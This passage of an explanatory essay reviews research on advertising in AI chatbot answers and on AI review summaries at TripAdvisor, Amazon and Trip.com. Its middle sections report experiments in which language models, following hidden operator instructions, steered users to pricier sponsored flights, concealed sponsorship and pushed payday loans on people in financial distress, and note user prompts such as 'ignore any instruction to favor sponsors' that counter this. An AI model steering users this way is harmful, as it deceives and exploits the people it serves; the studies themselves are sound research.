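In one version of the design, the model then writes the answer passage by passage, drawing each passage from either an ad or the ordinary material. A source is more likely to be used if it is more relevant or has a higher bid, and raising a setting called λ makes bids matter less. If an ad and the ordinary material are equally relevant but the ad is worth one unit more, the ad supplies the next passage 73% of the time when λ is 1 and about 52% when λ is 10. In experiments, this approach earned more revenue per ad than an earlier design that wrote only from ads, and its answers stayed closer to what the model would have written without advertising.

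The rule still lets an irrelevant ad in if its bid is high enough. It measures quality by how similar an answer is to the ad-free version, which doesn't show whether the advertised product is any good. An ad for an expensive loan is highly relevant to a question about overdue rent, and the lender can probably afford to bid a lot. The platform also decides how much the ordinary material is worth, so it could admit more ads by lowering that value.

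*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the answer's text unchanged. The model first writes an answer without ads, and the platform then inserts labeled ads between its passages. Advertisers submit the ad text in advance for the platform to check. They bid on categories such as hotels or airlines and never see the user's question. The platform is again selling a place for ads, but now in the middle of the answer.

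Xu and colleagues also asked 48 people in April 2025 about ads in AI answers. Thirty-one called them unacceptable and two called them acceptable. The most common concern was trust, including the fear of being swayed by ads they hadn't noticed. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

Advertisers and readers can disagree about where an ad should go even when the answer doesn't change. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 258 conversations and put the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs. They tended to prefer versions where the ad was harder to notice, and a "Sponsored" label moved their preferred position toward the end. An advertiser paying for attention would want the ad to be easy to notice. However, the participants were judging sample answers, and people who urgently need an answer may react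 differently.

### Can advertising pay for better answers?

Platforms can also spend advertising revenue on better AI. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a chatbot company without competitors that offers several plans that differ in quality of service, amount of advertising and price. Better answers cost more to compute. Ads make answers less useful, for example by steering a product comparison or by making users reluctant to share details. But better answers make ads more valuable, because a chatbot that can better identify what a user needs can choose a more suitable ad.

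A company that relies on subscriptions alone may offer nothing useful to people who would pay little. A good cheap plan would tempt premium subscribers to switch, so the company would have to cut its premium price to keep them. If users' valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the company loses more from that price cut than it gains by serving anyone in the lower half. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of these people. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) similarly credits the ad-supported free tier with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users.

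Ads in summaries can leave some users worse off, including subscribers who never see them. Suppose an ad-free plan is worth $30 a month to a heavy user, and a cheaper plan would leave her $10 better off after she paid for it. The company can charge her at most $20 for the ad-free plan, or she will switch. If ads on the cheaper plan reduce her gain from it to $6, the company can charge her $24 for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that when plans with some ads exist alongside ad-free ones, users of both kinds of plan do worse than they would if the company sold only subscriptions, though some users of the plans with the most advertising do better.

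A moderate cap on advertising can be better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit. A ban removes the money that pays for service to users on the lowest tier, while unlimited advertising makes the answers less useful. When computing gets cheaper, the company improves its answers and shows fewer ads on some plans, but total advertising revenue can still rise because each remaining ad is worth more. The company may therefore depend on advertisers as much as before, even though it shows fewer ads.

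Ji and colleagues assume, based on what companies have said about their products, that better answers make ads more valuable. Their model also leaves out competition, though a subscriber who faced a higher price might switch to another chatbot. Still, it shows that ads only other people see can make a platform's interests diverge from a subscriber's.

### Asking a model to favor a sponsor

A platform can put advertising into its answers without an auction by telling the model which products to favor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. They gave each model instructions, hidden from the user, to prioritize certain sponsoring airlines, but left it free to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost roughly half as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type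 of user, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against particular airlines wouldn't affect the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. A platform could therefore change how much its answers favor sponsors by switching models, without editing its instructions. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

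Telling the model to act only in the customer's interest worked for many models but not all. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more than they did without it, often over 90% of the time. A company could sincerely tell its assistant to put customers first and get the opposite result, so it would need to test what the assistant recommends.

In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a named airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so more than 90% of the time when it reasoned before answering. A separate model that checked the replies found no false statements about either flight. But on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out that flight's price. The models that omitted prices were mostly older or weaker.

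The distortion in this test was partly deliberate and partly a by-product. The operator told the models to prioritize sponsors but not to hide the sponsorship, and the models left out the disclosure anyway. An operator that wanted its assistant to disclose sponsorship would have to ask for that and check the replies.

The most serious results involved payday loans, which are short-term, expensive loans that can trap borrowers in debt. In this test, a user in severe financial trouble asked for advice from a model instructed to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so models don't inevitably follow such an instruction. All these models are at least about a year old, and current ones may behave differently.

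### What a short request can do

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten models whose weights are public and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tried adding a short request of up to about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message. The table shows the share of trials in which the models still recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

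| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The user's request for a table worked better than anything the booking site itself did. It brought GPT-4o's rate to zero, whereas the site's instruction to serve only the customer lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

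The title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that rule worked almost as well without a table. The user had, in effect, made the decision that the sponsor was trying to influence. This is easy when the options differ mainly in price and the model has a complete list of flights. Someone who wants the kettle with the best lid can't state her rule so simply, and a table won't help if the platform has removed the better kettle from the model's list. A shopper reading a ready-made summary above the reviews can't give the model a request.

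The payday-loan result was stronger than in the original study. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, including warnings against them, though they found few such warnings in a sample of 30 replies. They tried the protective requests only on the flight test, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped with payday loans. Someone desperate for money is unlikely to think of adding one, and Maier and colleagues conclude that protection has to come from how companies train their models.

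The exact rates depend on which model judges the responses. Of the same thousand flight recommendations, one model classified 47% as favoring the sponsor and another classified 71%. The effect of asking for a table is more certain, because the open models' rate was then below 2% whichever model judged them.

In tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed the model's recommendations, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations from about 12% to 90%. Platforms in the economic models distort more when doing so earns them more, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly followed the instruction unless the user plainly couldn't afford the flight. A platform could make recommendations depend much more on the commission by training its model on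 revenue.

### What chatbot companies sell now

Researchers wrote the sponsors' instructions in these experiments, so the results show what models do with such instructions, but not whether any company uses them. The advertising that companies say they sell is closer to the older kind, in which the ad is separate from the answer.

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Ji and colleagues, the company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but it uses the conversation to choose which ads to show. At launch, users could avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

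ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. It was open to advertisers in only one country in April and in 63 by late September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI announced that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers. By early December the rate was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season, according to the company's finance chief in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These rates scale up recent sales to a full year, and the latest followed a spike on Cyber Monday, so actual annual revenue could be much lower. Even $3 billion a year is only about $3 for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, some of whom see no ads.

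Other companies also match ads to what their AI systems discuss. Google sells ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and selects these ads using the user's query and the generated answer. Microsoft chooses ads in its Copilot assistant based on the conversation, and Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize ads across its apps. In Google's positive-only review summaries, the AI-written text is itself part of the advertising, but these summaries appear inside search ads, not in ordinary answers.

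These descriptions come from the companies, and users can't see the instructions behind an answer. If ads really are separate from answers, no advertiser can buy a better description of its kettle, which removes the most direct form of influence. A company that matches ads to the conversation still has a reason to change its answers, because mentioning products creates more opportunities to show ads. There is no evidence that any of these companies makes its answers more commercial for this reason, but live testing could do so unintentionally if ad revenue decided which version won. Someone who asks about a sticking kettle lid might then get a suggestion to buy a new kettle before any advice on fixing the old one.

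## Do deployed review summaries match the reviews?

Researchers have compared AI summaries with customer reviews on two large sites. On TripAdvisor, hotel summaries scored as more positive than guests' reviews. On Amazon, summaries were more positive about products whose sellers had probably bought fake reviews and more negative about goods that Amazon sells itself. The TripAdvisor results come from conference slides and the Amazon results from a preliminary draft. Neither study shows that a company chose to distort its summaries, and much of the TripAdvisor gap may come from how the researchers measured it.

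### The gap on TripAdvisor

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, collected the AI summaries and guest reviews of 905 hotels in 21 large American cities. They left out hotels that had no summary. The 96,630 reviews dated from November 2024 to October 2025. The average hotel had 107 reviews and a rating of 4.3 out of five stars.

Quan and Shen measured tone with VADER, a program that Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014. It looks up a text's words in a list of favorable and unfavorable words and gives the text a score between −1 and +1. The sentiment gap is the summary's score minus the average score of the hotel's reviews. Summaries averaged 0.94 and reviews 0.71, so the average gap was 0.23. This was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the gaps, so if the gaps followed a bell curve, about nine hotels in ten had a summary that scored above their reviews. The result held across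 cities and price levels, and also when Quan and Shen used only the latest six months of reviews.

The gap was widest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars, where it reached roughly 0.45, and it shrank toward zero as ratings approached five. The sample must have included few hotels rated that low, so the 0.45 figure is less certain than the average gap. The gap was also wider for hotels with few reviews than for those with many. Because summaries scored high for almost all hotels, they made hotels look more alike than the reviews did.

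Quan and Shen suggest two unintended causes, but they didn't test either. Companies train language models to sound helpful and inoffensive, which may lead the models to soften complaints. A model may also use stock phrases when a hotel has few reviews. A travel site that earns money from bookings could also gain from flattering its weaker hotels, and comparing scores can't show whether the flattery is deliberate.

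### What would a balanced summary score?

VADER adds up the ratings of a text's words, with adjustments for things like negation and emphasis, and converts the total S into a score:

S/√(S² + 15).

The score from this formula levels off quickly as the total rises. A total of 4 gives 0.72, 8 gives 0.90 and 12 gives 0.95. A single paragraph with several favorable words therefore scores close to 1 even if it contains a complaint or two. The average over many reviews can't get that high unless nearly every guest is happy, because each unhappy guest adds a separate low score.

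Suppose each favorable review of a hotel scores 0.9 and each unfavorable one scores −0.6. The summary contains ten opinion words, each worth +2 or −2, with the same proportion of positive words as there are favorable reviews.

| Favorable reviews out of ten | Average review score | Score of a matching summary | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.97 | +0.22 |
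| 8 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.72 | +0.42 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

All six summaries fully meet the standard of proportional coverage. Yet the gap is 0.22 for a hotel that nine guests in ten liked, almost the same as Quan and Shen's average. It widens for weaker hotels, peaks at 0.45 and then falls, which is also close to what they found. So a gap of 0.23 on this measure isn't enough to show that TripAdvisor's summaries leave complaints out. The example doesn't show that those summaries are balanced either, because its scores are invented.

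The calculation doesn't explain why hotels with few reviews had wider gaps than equally rated hotels with many, so the idea about stock phrases could still be right. To test it, researchers could have people write balanced summaries of the same hotels and score those with VADER too. Any gap beyond that of the human-written summaries would be real inflation. Researchers could also compare the summaries with the reviews complaint by complaint, as Bloomberg's reporters did with Amazon's summaries in 2023.

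Holtz, who discussed the study at the conference where Quan and Shen presented it, called the result striking but asked whether it would hold with other measures of sentiment. He also thought one site and one summarizer couldn't support a general claim that AI amplifies favorable language. He suggested repeating the work on sites such as Amazon, with different models and instructions. Varying the instructions would be especially useful for judging motive. If adding one sentence to the instructions made the summaries balanced, a company that knew this and left the sentence out would be choosing the distortion. Holtz disclosed that he was a paid part-time visiting researcher at OpenAI, but Quan and Shen also list the single site and the use of VADER as limitations.

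No sentiment score would reveal whether a summary left out a serious warning, as TripAdvisor's summaries of unsafe hotels seem to have done.

### Why repetitive reviews count for more

The Amazon study compares the summaries of different products to find which products get more positive summaries than their ratings would predict. This avoids comparing one paragraph with an average of many reviews. The study starts from the first step of Amazon's system, in which software looks for themes that many reviews share.

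In their January draft, Zhai and Ching describe writing a review as drawing topics from a collection. Genuine buyers draw from a large collection because their experiences with the product differ. People paid to write a review may hardly have used the product, so they draw from a small collection of general merits. They also tend to write more, so they draw more often. Fake reviews therefore repeat the same few topics.

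Suppose 20 of another kettle's 100 reviews are fake. Each fake review praises two of four general merits (speed, looks, ease of use and value), and each merit gets ten fake mentions. The 80 genuine reviews each cover one of 20 topics, including those four merits, and each topic gets four genuine mentions. The four merits then have 14 mentions each, while the other 16 topics, including a sticking lid, have four each.

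If the software keeps only the four most common themes, the summary omits the lid. Of the 56 remaining mentions, 40 come from fake reviews. Fake reviews are a fifth of all the reviews and would have a fifth of the weight in an average star rating, but they supply 71% of the mentions behind the summary. Even if half the genuine mentions were complaints, 86% of the 56 mentions would be favorable.

Zhai and Ching point out that making the software more accurate would make this worse. The repeated merits are the most common themes, so software that finds common themes more reliably will pick up more of them. The designers would have to remove the fake reviews before summarizing, or give less weight to reviews that closely resemble one another.

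Sellers could also manipulate the summaries deliberately. The week Amazon launched the feature, Hollenbeck, who helped estimate what fake reviews cost Amazon and its shoppers, predicted that it would "immediately" become a target for manipulation (Marketplace, *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions*, 2023). The bias that Zhai and Ching describe would arise even if no seller knew about the summaries.

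### Testing the idea on Amazon

Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, the April revision of their draft, use data on 16,851 products, slightly fewer than before. The products came from the first seven pages of results for 159 popular searches on 29 September 2025. Nobody outside the fake-review trade knows for certain which reviews are fake, so the study relies on three substitutes:

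- **Goods that Amazon sells itself**, about 30% of the sample. Earlier research found that Amazon very rarely buys reviews, so these products should have few fakes.
- **Products with low grades from RateBud**, a website that rates how credible a product's reviews are. These "suspect" products should have more fakes.
- **Reviews that earlier studies had identified as fake.** These are five-star reviews of products whose sellers bought reviews, by people whom researchers had flagged as fake reviewers.

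The identified reviews allow the most direct test. Fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 themes each from Amazon's summary of the product, compared with 0.21 for genuine reviews and 0.26 for genuine five-star reviews. Zhai and Ching estimated which reviews mentioned a theme by looking for its exact phrase or a sentence with a similar meaning. They also found that fake reviews mentioned more themes than genuine ones when they replaced Amazon's list of themes with lists from two standard theme-finding programs.

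Part of the difference comes from length. Fake reviews averaged 58 words, compared with 46 for genuine reviews and 43 for genuine five-star reviews. Fake reviews had about 0.69 theme mentions per 100 words and genuine five-star reviews had about 0.59, so adjusting for length reduces the gap between them from 55% to about 17%. Fake reviews get extra weight in the summary either way, but their lead over genuine five-star reviews seems to come more from length than from repetition.

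The other two substitutes compare whole products by their number of theme mentions per review. Suspect products averaged 0.75, compared with 0.40 for the rest. This difference could arise because Amazon shows at most eight themes, which limits the count for popular products with a lot to discuss. When Zhai and Ching looked only at products with fewer than eight themes, the difference between suspect products and others shrank by about a third, and the difference between outside sellers' goods and Amazon's shrank by half.

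### Whose summaries were kinder?

If fake reviews carry extra weight, summaries should be more favorable where fakes are common. Zhai and Ching measured favorability by averaging the theme labels, counting each positive label as 1, each neutral one as 0 and each negative one as −1. As a second measure, they had a language model, GPT-4.1, read each paragraph and estimate on a scale from 1 to 5 how good a shopper would think the product was. They then compared products in the same category and on the same page of search results, adjusting for their average ratings.

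| | Sold by Amazon, compared with other products | Suspect, compared with other products |
|---|---|---|
| Average theme label (−1 to 1) | −0.047 | +0.044 |
| Tone of the paragraph (1 to 5) | −0.086 | +0.116 |
| Sales rank after August 2023 | About 10% worse | About 20% better |

The differences in tone are statistically clear but small. The difference of −0.047 for goods sold by Amazon is equivalent to one theme label in 21 changing from positive to neutral. In the same data, a paragraph's tone rises by about 0.12 for every tenth of a star in the average rating. Summaries for goods sold by Amazon therefore had the tone expected for products rated about 0.07 stars lower, and summaries for suspect products had the tone expected for products rated a tenth of a star higher.

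The products may differ in ways other than their reviews, so Zhai and Ching used prices to test whether fake reviews caused the difference in tone between Amazon's goods and other sellers' goods. A seller who buys a review usually refunds the reviewer's purchase, so faking reviews of a $200 product costs far more than faking reviews of a $20 one. Expensive products should therefore have few fake reviews, whoever sells them. Among products above $100, the difference in tone disappeared, as expected if fake reviews had caused it.

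This test is helpful but not decisive. Cheap products from outside sellers are also more likely to come from unfamiliar brands, whose genuine reviews may differ from those of established brands. The price test also isn't limited to comparisons within a search page, so it compares quite different kinds of products.

The RateBud grades are an imperfect guide to which products have paid reviews. The suspect group includes every product graded C, D, E or F, but 70% of those products have a C, which RateBud describes as "Good". Zhai and Ching got largely similar results when they counted only the lowest grades as suspect, but few products had those grades. RateBud also bases its grades partly on the text of the reviews, which makes the comparison somewhat circular. If it marks products down for repetitive reviews, suspect products will tend to have repetitive reviews whether or not anyone paid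 for them.

### What happened to sales

Amazon launched the summaries in August 2023, so Zhai and Ching looked for a change in sales ranks at that point. They used daily ranks from 2022 to 2024, which were available for about 70% of the products. They compared the change in each group's ranks after the launch with the change for similar products on the same search pages.

Relative to those products, products from Amazon's own stock fell about 10% in rank and suspect products rose about 20%. A product in 1,000th place would have dropped to about 1,100th if it came from Amazon's stock and climbed to about 800th if it was suspect. In the months before the launch, both groups' ranks had moved similarly to those of other products. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 2% to 22% worse for Amazon's stock and about 6% to 33% better for suspect products.

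The timing makes the summaries a plausible cause, but the study's product selection is a larger problem. Zhai and Ching chose products from popular search results in September 2025, two years after the launch. Suspect products that lost sales in 2024 were less likely to appear there, so the sample favors those that did well. RateBud's grades also date from the end of the period. If a seller began buying reviews in late 2023, the fake reviews themselves would have raised its sales, and it would have had a poor grade by 2025. The study would then wrongly attribute the gain to the summaries.

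The label "sold by Amazon" has a similar weakness, since several sellers can share one product page and take turns as its main seller. Zhai and Ching checked the history and found that Amazon had been the main seller 80% of the time for products with this label and 6% of the time for the others. The label separates the two groups reasonably well, so this weakness affects the result for Amazon's stock less than the result for suspect products. But any other change in late 2023 that helped outside sellers at Amazon's expense would produce the same pattern.

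A stronger test would compare shoppers who saw the summaries with shoppers who didn't, for the same products on the same days. Amazon could easily run this test and probably has, because it first showed the feature to only some of its American shoppers.

### What the pattern says about motive

Amazon's summaries described its own goods less kindly than outside sellers' goods with the same ratings, so simple self-preference doesn't explain the results. Fake reviews don't appear to be hiding such favoritism either, since Zhai and Ching found no sign of it among products above $100, where fakes are rare.

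The difference between other sellers' products and Amazon's own disappears above $100, which fits fake reviews better than a plan to earn more commission. A percentage commission brings in more money on expensive products, so the commission motive should be at least as strong above $100 as below it. Commissions could still explain the direction of the difference. In the earlier example, a platform paid from revenue gained from vague summaries of outside sellers' goods because it didn't pay to make those goods. By that reasoning, Amazon would gain more from inflating other sellers' products than its own.

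If fake reviews were the reason that outside sellers' goods had more favorable summaries, adjusting for RateBud's grades should shrink the difference. When Zhai and Ching made this adjustment, the difference hardly changed. Either RateBud misses most of the fake reviews, or something else about outside sellers' goods makes their summaries more favorable.

A comparison between products also can't detect inflation that they all share. If Amazon tuned its system to make every summary sound slightly better than the reviews, the difference between the two groups would stay the same. The study is therefore evidence against favoritism toward Amazon's own stock, but it leaves open whether Amazon inflates summaries in general. The exaggerated complaints that Bloomberg found in 2023 are evidence against general inflation, but there were only a handful of them.

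Zhai and Ching attribute the problem to a flawed objective. The designers built the software to find common themes, but not to check whether those themes came from honest customers. The problem is therefore a by-product of the design, but Amazon has little immediate financial reason to fix it, since fake reviews bring it sales.

### Do language models lean positive on their own?

A company might not need to tune a summarizer toward praise if language models already leaned that way. The product review figures in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* don't support the claim that they do, although news coverage of the study suggests it. A UC San Diego press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, attributes the study's results to "a positive framing" in the models' summaries.

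The figures come from the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). Four models each summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, one at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table groups the changes in label from review to summary by direction.

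| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary more negative than the review | Neutral or negative review became positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Three of the models made reviews sound worse about as often as they made them sound better. Phi-3-mini made reviews sound worse more than twice as often as it made them sound better. Alessa and colleagues themselves concluded that the models "tend to downplay positive sentiment in product reviews".

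The totals could still hide a bias in favor of bad products. Suppose 80% of the reviews were positive and 10% were negative. GPT-3.5-turbo would then have toned down about one in ten positive reviews and more than half of the negative ones. Both changes move toward neutral, but toning down the negative reviews would greatly help poorly rated products. The actual shares of positive and negative reviews would show whether this happened and whether the results agree with the wide gaps that Quan and Shen found at weaker hotels.

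Some of the changes may be labeling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings for 92% of 500 Amazon reviews, according to the peer-review discussion of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. If it mislabeled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, up to about 15% of pairs would appear to differ even if every summary were perfect, which is as many as the study found for three of the four models. The actual number of errors is probably lower, because GPT-4o-mini may misread a review and its summary in the same way.

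A changed label can also be a sign of a good summary. One reviewer praised a tablet's price, apps and light weight, complained about its storage and battery, and said she was returning it. GPT-4o-mini labeled her review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary kept some of the praise, most of the complaints and the return. The study counts the changed label as a distortion, but the return is the most important thing in the review for a shopper to know.

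The overall rate of changed labels rose from 21.9% to 26.4% in the published version. Both figures average product reviews with news interviews, where changes were more common for most models. The increase came after Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the label of 28% and 27% of product reviews. Their summaries were also noticeably closer to the first third of a review than to its middle third in 20% and 24% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for the older models. This emphasis on the opening would most distort summaries of reviews that begin with praise and mention the fault later.

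When Alessa and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment of the text, the share of changed labels rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that relied heavily on the opening of the review tripled. The most effective method, which a shop would have trouble defending to its customers, reduced changed labels to 13.6% by making negative words less likely to appear.

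All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Amazon also uses a small model, but that model works from themes found across many reviews. The study's models condensed single reviews that averaged more than 2,000 tokens, many times the length of an ordinary Amazon review, so their error rates may not apply to summaries on live sites.

### What a misreported review does to a buyer

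The published version of the study added a test in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely to purchase". ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* correctly reports it as a difference of 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

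The choice of summaries explains much of this effect. In the peer-review discussion, Alessa and colleagues said that they used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The result therefore applies to summaries that get a review badly wrong, but the abstract and the UC San Diego press release present it as the effect of reading AI summaries in general.

Even so, the effect on buyers is large enough to take seriously. Participants would also have paid 4.5% more for the same product after reading one of these summaries. The reported statistics imply that the 70 people made around 660 choices, and the main significance test treats those choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The 32-point difference would probably still be significant under a stricter test. The effect on real purchases may be smaller, because a shopper on a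 live site also sees the star rating and can read other reviews.

Across the four models in the first version, about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that toned down praise would reduce that average, and might well make it negative for Phi-3-mini, which toned down praise far more often.

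## How do summaries change what people buy and what they later write?

Studies on Trip.com and Amazon found that people buy more when they can read an AI summary of the reviews. Summaries also affect the reviews buyers later write, which go into the next summary. A platform would welcome the extra sales, but they don't show whether readers made better choices.

### More bookings, less reading

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. A summary of a hotel's reviews raised the purchase rate. Users also spent less effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead.

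Users preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read, and orders rose most when a summary added information that wasn't already obvious from the human reviews. A travel site that wants bookings therefore has some reason to avoid gushing summaries, though a neutral summary could still leave out a complaint.

Looking at more hotels should help travelers choose, provided the summaries show how the hotels differ. Juanjo Rodriguez, chief AI officer at the hotel data company Lighthouse, complained to the travel news site PhocusWire that the summaries "all look very similar". Quan and Shen's TripAdvisor results support that complaint.

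*Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates that summaries raised sales on Amazon by about 16%. The study uses 48,019 monthly records covering 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024. Its difference-in-differences method takes the change in sales of products that received a summary and subtracts the change over the same months for products that didn't.

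The effect was about 18% for "search" products, which shoppers can judge from a description, and 10% for "experience" products, which they have to use first. It was also larger for products whose average rating varied more from month to month, and there was weaker evidence that it was larger for highly rated products. If summaries increased sales mainly by making bad products look better, the effect should have been larger for products with low ratings. Because these figures are averages over thousands of products, some products could still have gained unfairly, like the suspect products whose sales ranks improved in Zhai and Ching's study.

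Summaries raised sales least for products with a moderate number of new reviews. Wang and Wang's equation implies that summaries raise sales by 38% for a product that gained no reviews in a month, 7% for one that gained about 400, and 16% for one that gained 10,000. They argue that summaries become more useful once there are too many reviews to read. But their measure counts new reviews, which also rise when a product sells well, so the pattern is hard to interpret.

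A larger problem with the 16% figure is that it may partly reflect sales that moved between products. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Wang and Wang estimated them from sales ranks, and one product can climb the ranking only if others fall. Suppose products with summaries and products without them each sell 100 units. If the summaries shift seven sales to the products that have them, the totals become 107 and 93, a difference of about 15%, even though Amazon's total sales haven't changed.

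Amazon also chose which products got summaries. Wang and Wang point out that sellers had no say in this, and that sales of products with and without summaries moved similarly before the launch. Amazon could still have started with products that it expected to do well.

### Summary first or reviews first?

Amazon puts its summary above the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much that position matters. They showed 278 American adults a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a box of garbage bags, and asked them to imagine buying each one for a friend.

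Participants first read the seller's description. Half of them then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers took the summaries from Amazon and rewrote each into a favorable and an unfavorable version covering the same features. The reviews were real, and each set was either all favorable or all unfavorable.

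The table shows how far a summary moved people's opinion of a product in the summary's direction. The figures follow from the study's regression and apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

| | Unfavorable summary | Favorable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before reviews | 1.48 points | 0.30 points |
| Summary after reviews | 0.62 points | 0.16 points |

An unfavorable summary at the top of the page changed opinions by far the most. Part of the gap between the effects of unfavorable and favorable summaries may come from the scale, since people who have just read a seller's description may have more room to move down than up. The results for likelihood of buying were similar.

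A platform that earns money from sales would therefore gain more from softening complaints in summaries than from adding praise. It could also more than halve the effect of an unfavorable summary just by moving it below the reviews.

Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and they could overturn opinions people had formed from the summary. When the summary and reviews conflicted, 48% of likelihood-of-buying ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, compared with 24% after they read the reviews. The experiment showed everyone the reviews, but shoppers on a live site can stop at the summary, and the Trip.com result suggests that more of them do.

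Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. If the result holds up, telling people to distrust AI may not help much, because these participants already said they trusted the reviews more.

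Real summaries usually mix praise and complaints, so they probably influence people less than the rewritten ones did. All four items were also search products, and people may rely on summaries differently when they choose a novel or a restaurant.

### Fewer reviews, and higher ratings

TripAdvisor introduced summaries for some hotels in November 2023, while Expedia had none. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to study what guests wrote afterward. For 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York that had a TripAdvisor summary, it compared each hotel's reviews on the two sites for three months before and after the launch.

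Relative to Expedia, the number of TripAdvisor reviews fell by about 18% a month. Reviews became about 4% shorter, though the evidence for this is weaker, and the average rating rose by 0.056 stars. Both sites cover the same hotels, so a renovation or a new manager should affect reviews on both and can't easily explain the difference.

The number of reviews fell by about 21% where the summary was easy to read and 14% where it was harder to read. It also fell more where the summary drew on many reviews. Some guests may have seen no point in repeating what the summary already covered.

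The share of reviews that were strongly negative fell by 1.2 percentage points. It fell by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars and showed no clear change at better hotels. The 1.2-point drop is too small to support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the overall decline in reviews came mainly from strongly negative ones. Suppose a hotel used to get 100 reviews, ten of them strongly negative. After the launch it gets 82, of which 8.8%, or about seven, are strongly negative. Strongly negative reviews fall faster in this example, by 28% compared with 17% for the rest, but they make up only about three of the 18 missing reviews.

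The drop in strongly negative reviews is still large enough to explain most of the rise in ratings. If those reviews give one star and the others average 4.5, cutting their share by 1.2 percentage points raises the average by about 0.04 stars.

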